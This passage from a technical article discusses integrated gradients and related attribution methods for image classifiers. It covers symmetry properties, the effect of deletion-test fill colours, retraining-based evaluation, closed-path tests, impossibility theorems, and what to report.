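Salek and Enguehard's 2025 method also changes the path, searching for one that avoids high gradients. For a function like F, every path from a given baseline gives the same attributions, so the value of these methods depends on how strongly the pixels interact.

### What symmetry means

Sarpong and Commey also state that Guided IG violates the symmetry axiom, while Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies it. The axiom requires two pixels that a model treats interchangeably to get equal attributions if they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. The survey defines symmetry the same way.

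Guided IG preserves symmetry. When two interchangeable pixels have equal values, their derivatives are equal, so Guided IG selects both or neither. Because they start equal, they stay equal along the whole path. This doesn't contradict the theorem that IG's straight path is the only fixed path that preserves symmetry for every model, because Guided IG chooses a new path for each model.

The survey's reason for its claim, that a path based on gradients is no longer permutation-equivariant, is also wrong. A method is permutation-equivariant if renumbering the pixels only renumbers the attributions. Guided IG meets this condition because it selects pixels by the size of their derivatives, not by their position in a list, so the path is renumbered in the same way. A program could break this symmetry by settling ties by pixel number, but the published pseudocode selects every pixel at or below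 the cut-off.

Zhuo and Ge use a slightly different condition for IG². They require equal values only in the input, because their procedure then produces equal values in the baseline.

Kim and colleagues prove that Spectral IG has a different property, geometric symmetry. If rotating a picture by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the model's output, then rotating or reflecting both the input and the baseline rotates or reflects the attribution map in the same way. This property doesn't imply the ordinary symmetry axiom, which Spectral IG can violate. One example uses a two-by-two-pixel picture that is white except for a black lower-right corner, a black baseline, and a model that multiplies the two upper pixels. Those two pixels are interchangeable and both go from 0 to 1, so IG gives each 0.5. With ω = 0.4, Spectral IG gives the left one 0.28 and the right one 0.72, because the strongest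 pattern brightens them at different rates.

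## Testing the attribution and reporting it

An attribution method can score well on one test and poorly on another for the same network. In the 2026 measurements by Myana and colleagues, IDGI had the best accuracy information score on four of six networks, but its maps overlapped least with the objects on all six. These tests measure different things, and each can give misleading results.

### The fill colour in deletion and insertion tests

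A program can't delete a pixel without putting something in its place. In a linear model with weights w_i, replacing pixel i with a fill value f_i lowers the score by

w_i(x_i − f_i)

This is exactly the pixel's IG attribution with baseline f. IG therefore gives the best possible ranking when its baseline is the colour the test deletes to, such as black or grey.

For F = x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (0.9, 0.6), a black baseline gives attributions of 0.9 and 1.2, so pixel 2 ranks first. A grey baseline of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.2, so pixel 1 ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but each scores better than the other only in a deletion test that uses its own baseline.

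Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result. For linear models, a zero fill makes IG and gradient times input optimal, while a fill that adds uniform noise makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. (As printed, the noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the score through pixels with positive weights, and the order that minimises the deletion score is the gradient's in reverse. Either way, only the weights matter and the pixel values drop out.)

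They also ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with over 15 attribution methods, more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and various fills for the deleted pixels, including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, as it did for a vision transformer. The problem therefore extends beyond linear models, though these experiments don't separate the effect of matching the baseline to the fill from the effect of each fill damaging the picture differently.

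Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues used the network's activations to measure the distance from each partly restored picture to the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures close to it. A method can therefore score well on insertion by quickly bringing the picture's activations close to those of training pictures.

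None of the tested fills was neutral. The fills that removed the most information also made the pictures least like the training data, and the network confidently predicted a class for most pictures made of fill alone. A generated background doesn't solve this, because if a network recognises huskies by the surrounding snow, the generator will fill the gap with snow again. Picard and colleagues propose using as the fill a picture optimised to bring the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise, but the picture has to be made separately for each network.

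*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* raises the opposite concern, that a fill different from the attribution's baseline can also bias the test. The attribution explains the change in the prediction from that baseline, so a test with another fill measures a different change. I would use the matching fill to check one map against its own baseline, and several fills to compare methods, including some that no method uses as a baseline.

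Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower deletion score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better. It replaces deleted pixels with the average value of each colour channel and integrates over deletion percentages from 0 to 90, so a perfect score would be near 90 instead of 1.

### What a ranking can't show

Miglani and colleagues scored faithfulness by the area between two deletion curves, one made by deleting the pixels with the highest attribution first and the other by deleting those with the lowest first. This improves on a single deletion curve because damage that lowers both curves equally cancels out. But the cancellation is incomplete, because deleting scattered pixels damages a picture differently from deleting a solid patch.

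The lowest-first curve is useful for examining the flat region. If large negative attributions are real, removing those pixels should raise the score. It does for the two-pixel function F, but hardly at all for G.

But the area can't show that the sizes in G's map are wrong. IG gives (3.4, −2.4), while a sensible attribution would be about (1, 0). Both rank pixel 1 above pixel 2, so they get the same score. Deletion and insertion have the same limit because they also use only the order of the pixels.

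In 2024, Blücher and others proposed a closely related score, symmetric relevance gain, to make rankings agree across fills. Picard and colleagues tried it on more methods and fills and found that some disagreement remained.

Information curves plot the network's performance against the amount of information in a partly restored picture. The softmax information curve measures performance by the class probability, and the accuracy information curve measures it by the share of pictures classified correctly. Myana and colleagues used a version that starts with a blurred picture, so the circularity can return for methods with a blurred baseline. Scattered pixels can also add a lot of detail without revealing a recognisable object, which probably gives compact maps an advantage. On ResNet-101, plain IG had the best accuracy information score of six methods, 0.684, even though IDGI beat it on insertion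 and deletion.

### Human-drawn regions and Grad-CAM

Overlap with a box or outline drawn by a person measures how well the attribution map locates the object. If a network relies on snow in the background, an accurate map should score poorly because it highlights the snow instead of the object. An edge detector that ignores the network provides a useful minimum score for comparison, and on Open Images it scored higher than integrated gradients (IG).

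Grad-CAM also outscored IG and Guided IG on ImageNet in the Guided IG paper's own results. The table gives Kapishnikov and colleagues' scores for Inception on ImageNet and for a ResNet on Open Images. The localisation scores use a black baseline, and the information scores use the average of a black and a white baseline.

| Method | ImageNet, localisation | ImageNet, softmax information | Open Images, localisation | Open Images, softmax information |
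| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.371 | 0.606 | 0.537 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.499 | 0.557 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.516 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.739 | 0.474 | 0.662 |
| IG summed over regions (XRAI) | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.631 | 0.843 |

Most of Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet could come from marking whole regions instead of single pixels. Its maps are coarse because it works on a late layer, often a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and then enlarges the result. XRAI, in the last row, divides the picture into segments and adds up the IG attributions within each, and this brings IG level with Grad-CAM.

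Grad-CAM also avoids much of the saturation problem. In many networks, only averaging and a linear layer lie between the last feature maps and the logits, so a logit's gradient with respect to those maps is constant, however flat the output curve is along the path from a blank image.

Grad-CAM is therefore a strong choice for locating the evidence in an ImageNet photograph, and it takes little compute. Beating IG doesn't show that a pixel-level method locates objects best. The scores don't show that Grad-CAM is more accurate about individual pixels, and Sarpong and Commey point out that its usual form doesn't divide the change in output among the pixels. Its lead also disappeared on Open Images, where its localisation score was below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

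### Sensitivity to small noise

Myana and colleagues report sensitivity to noise in both an absolute and a relative version:

absolute = max ‖A(x + η) − A(x)‖

relative = max (‖A(x + η) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖) / (‖η‖ / ‖x‖)

Here A is the map and η is the noise added to the picture x. Dividing every attribution by 100 improves the absolute score a hundredfold and leaves the relative score unchanged. The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad appears about five times as stable as IG by the absolute score (0.139 against 0.687) but less than a third as stable by the relative score (102 against 30).

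Neither version tests whether the map is right. If a small change to the picture changes how the network uses its pixels, an accurate map should change too. The test also tries only a limited number of random changes, here 50 per picture, so it can miss the worst one.

### Retraining and known answers

Hooker and others proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to test whether accuracy falls after pixels are deleted because information is missing or because the pictures look unfamiliar to the network. The method deletes the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the dataset, trains a new network on the results and measures its accuracy. A good attribution should make the accuracy drop sharply, but many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

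"Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme" argues that negative attributions cause much of this. A feature shared by two classes can receive a negative attribution for one of them because it is stronger evidence for the other. Removing the highest attributions first leaves such features in place, and the new network learns to use them.

In one test of IG, the researchers deleted 90% of the pixels in three ways. Keeping the top-ranked tenth gave over 20% higher accuracy after retraining than keeping the bottom-ranked tenth, so IG had found useful pixels. Deleting the pixels with the largest absolute attributions gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random deletion. Ranking by absolute value matters for saturated networks because the flat region can add large negative attributions, which ordinary ROAR deletes last.

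A more serious problem with retraining is that the new network may use pixels the original one ignored. If a picture contains two sufficient clues and the original network uses only one, accuracy can stay high even after the pixels that a correct attribution ranks highest are removed. The same paper therefore proposes keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining only the network's last layer. This preserves most of the original network and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, is 100 times faster than full retraining.

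Attributions can be tested directly on a model for which the correct attributions are known. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses models built to recognise specified patterns of atoms in molecules, and examines exactly how IG fails on some of them. It also notes that a perfect ranking score shows only that some threshold separates the relevant atoms from the rest. In practice nobody knows that threshold, and the sizes of the attributions may still be wrong.

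As of October 2026, there seems to be no comparable study of image classifiers with hand-built saturation. The two-pixel functions F and G are a small substitute, and are good for testing an implementation because their correct IG values are known.

### The closed-path test

Kapishnikov and colleagues test attributions on a round trip from a photograph A to a random point B, then to another random point C and back to A. They attribute the change in output on each of the three stretches and add up the results for each pixel. The output returns to its starting value, so completeness makes the total over all pixels zero. They also expect the sum for each individual pixel to be zero.

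That expectation comes from defining the true attribution as the average over all possible paths between two points. Reversing a round trip flips the sign of its attributions, so the average over all round trips is zero for each pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues treat the attribution from a single random round trip as an estimate of that average and measure its squared distance from zero.

The test used 50 trips on each of 200 ImageNet photographs. On Inception, the mean squared error was 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for IG and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Guided IG, so Guided IG's root-mean-square error was about half as large. Guided IG also did better on MobileNet and ResNet.

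However, the attributions from a single round trip can be far from zero even without noise. For F = x₁x₂, IG gives the two pixels totals of −1/2 and 1/2 on a trip from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and straight back to (0, 0). The Shapley–Shubik rule, which averages over orders, gives the same values, as does Guided IG if it moves tied pixels together. The nonzero values come from the interaction between the pixels.

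The IG attributions for the path from B to C exactly cancel those for the path from C to B. If B and C come from the same distribution, the average IG attribution is therefore zero for any model, and the test measures only how much attributions vary between individual paths.

A method can get a perfect score without identifying which pixels matter. If it divides every change in output equally among all pixels, each pixel's shares add up to zero over any round trip. The closed-path result is evidence that Guided IG's attributions vary less with the route, but not that they are more accurate.

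### What complete attributions can't reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the question someone has. For example, two models might each take a single pixel as input, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 0.8. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.7, then falls with a slope of −1. Both output 0.8 at the input, so IG gives the pixel an attribution of 0.8 in each model, even though making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

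Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. Suppose a user wants to tell which of two behaviours a model shows when pixel j changes by up to δ and the other pixels stay fixed. The user sees the attribution map but has no other information about the model. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each behaviour, taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

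specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the map and guesses at random can already reach equality. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel gets the attribution of its own function.
2. The baseline value of pixel j lies outside the range of changes being studied.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with two linear pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can do this for piecewise linear behaviours.

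The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear in this sense, including IG and Guided IG. IDGI falls outside it because it isn't linear, but that doesn't make it any better at predicting local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

This result describes the worst case, so maps of trained networks may still be informative. It also concerns changes near the input, whereas IG divides up the change in output between the baseline and the input. For sufficiently small changes to a pixel, the plain gradient reliably measures how the output responds, as it was designed to do, even where the output curve is flat.

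Bilodeau and colleagues then tested attribution methods on networks trained on three small image datasets. The methods had to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output depended much on that pixel. IG, the gradient and three other methods all did about as well as random guessing. These results are less general than the theorem because the tests used single pixels, which usually matter little in a photograph, and only 20 steps for IG.

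Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works best for a narrow question, such as whether a watermark affects the prediction.

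### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. For IG on a network that may saturate, I would report at least the following:

- The output used, because logits, probabilities and log-odds can flatten at different points.
- The baseline's pixel values and the pixel scaling, because an array of zeros can be black or grey.
- The output curve, because a single number can't show an early dip or a second rise.
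- The saturation point α* and its threshold, because the same curve gives a later α* at 99% than at 90%.
- The number, spacing and weights of the steps, because a narrow jump can fall between two gradients.
- The completeness gap as a share of the change in output, because a small absolute gap can still be most of a small change.
- The size of the flat region's attributions relative to the rest, because large contributions can cancel in the total.
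- The map with and without the flat region, because a conclusion that holds for only one of them needs a test on images off the path.
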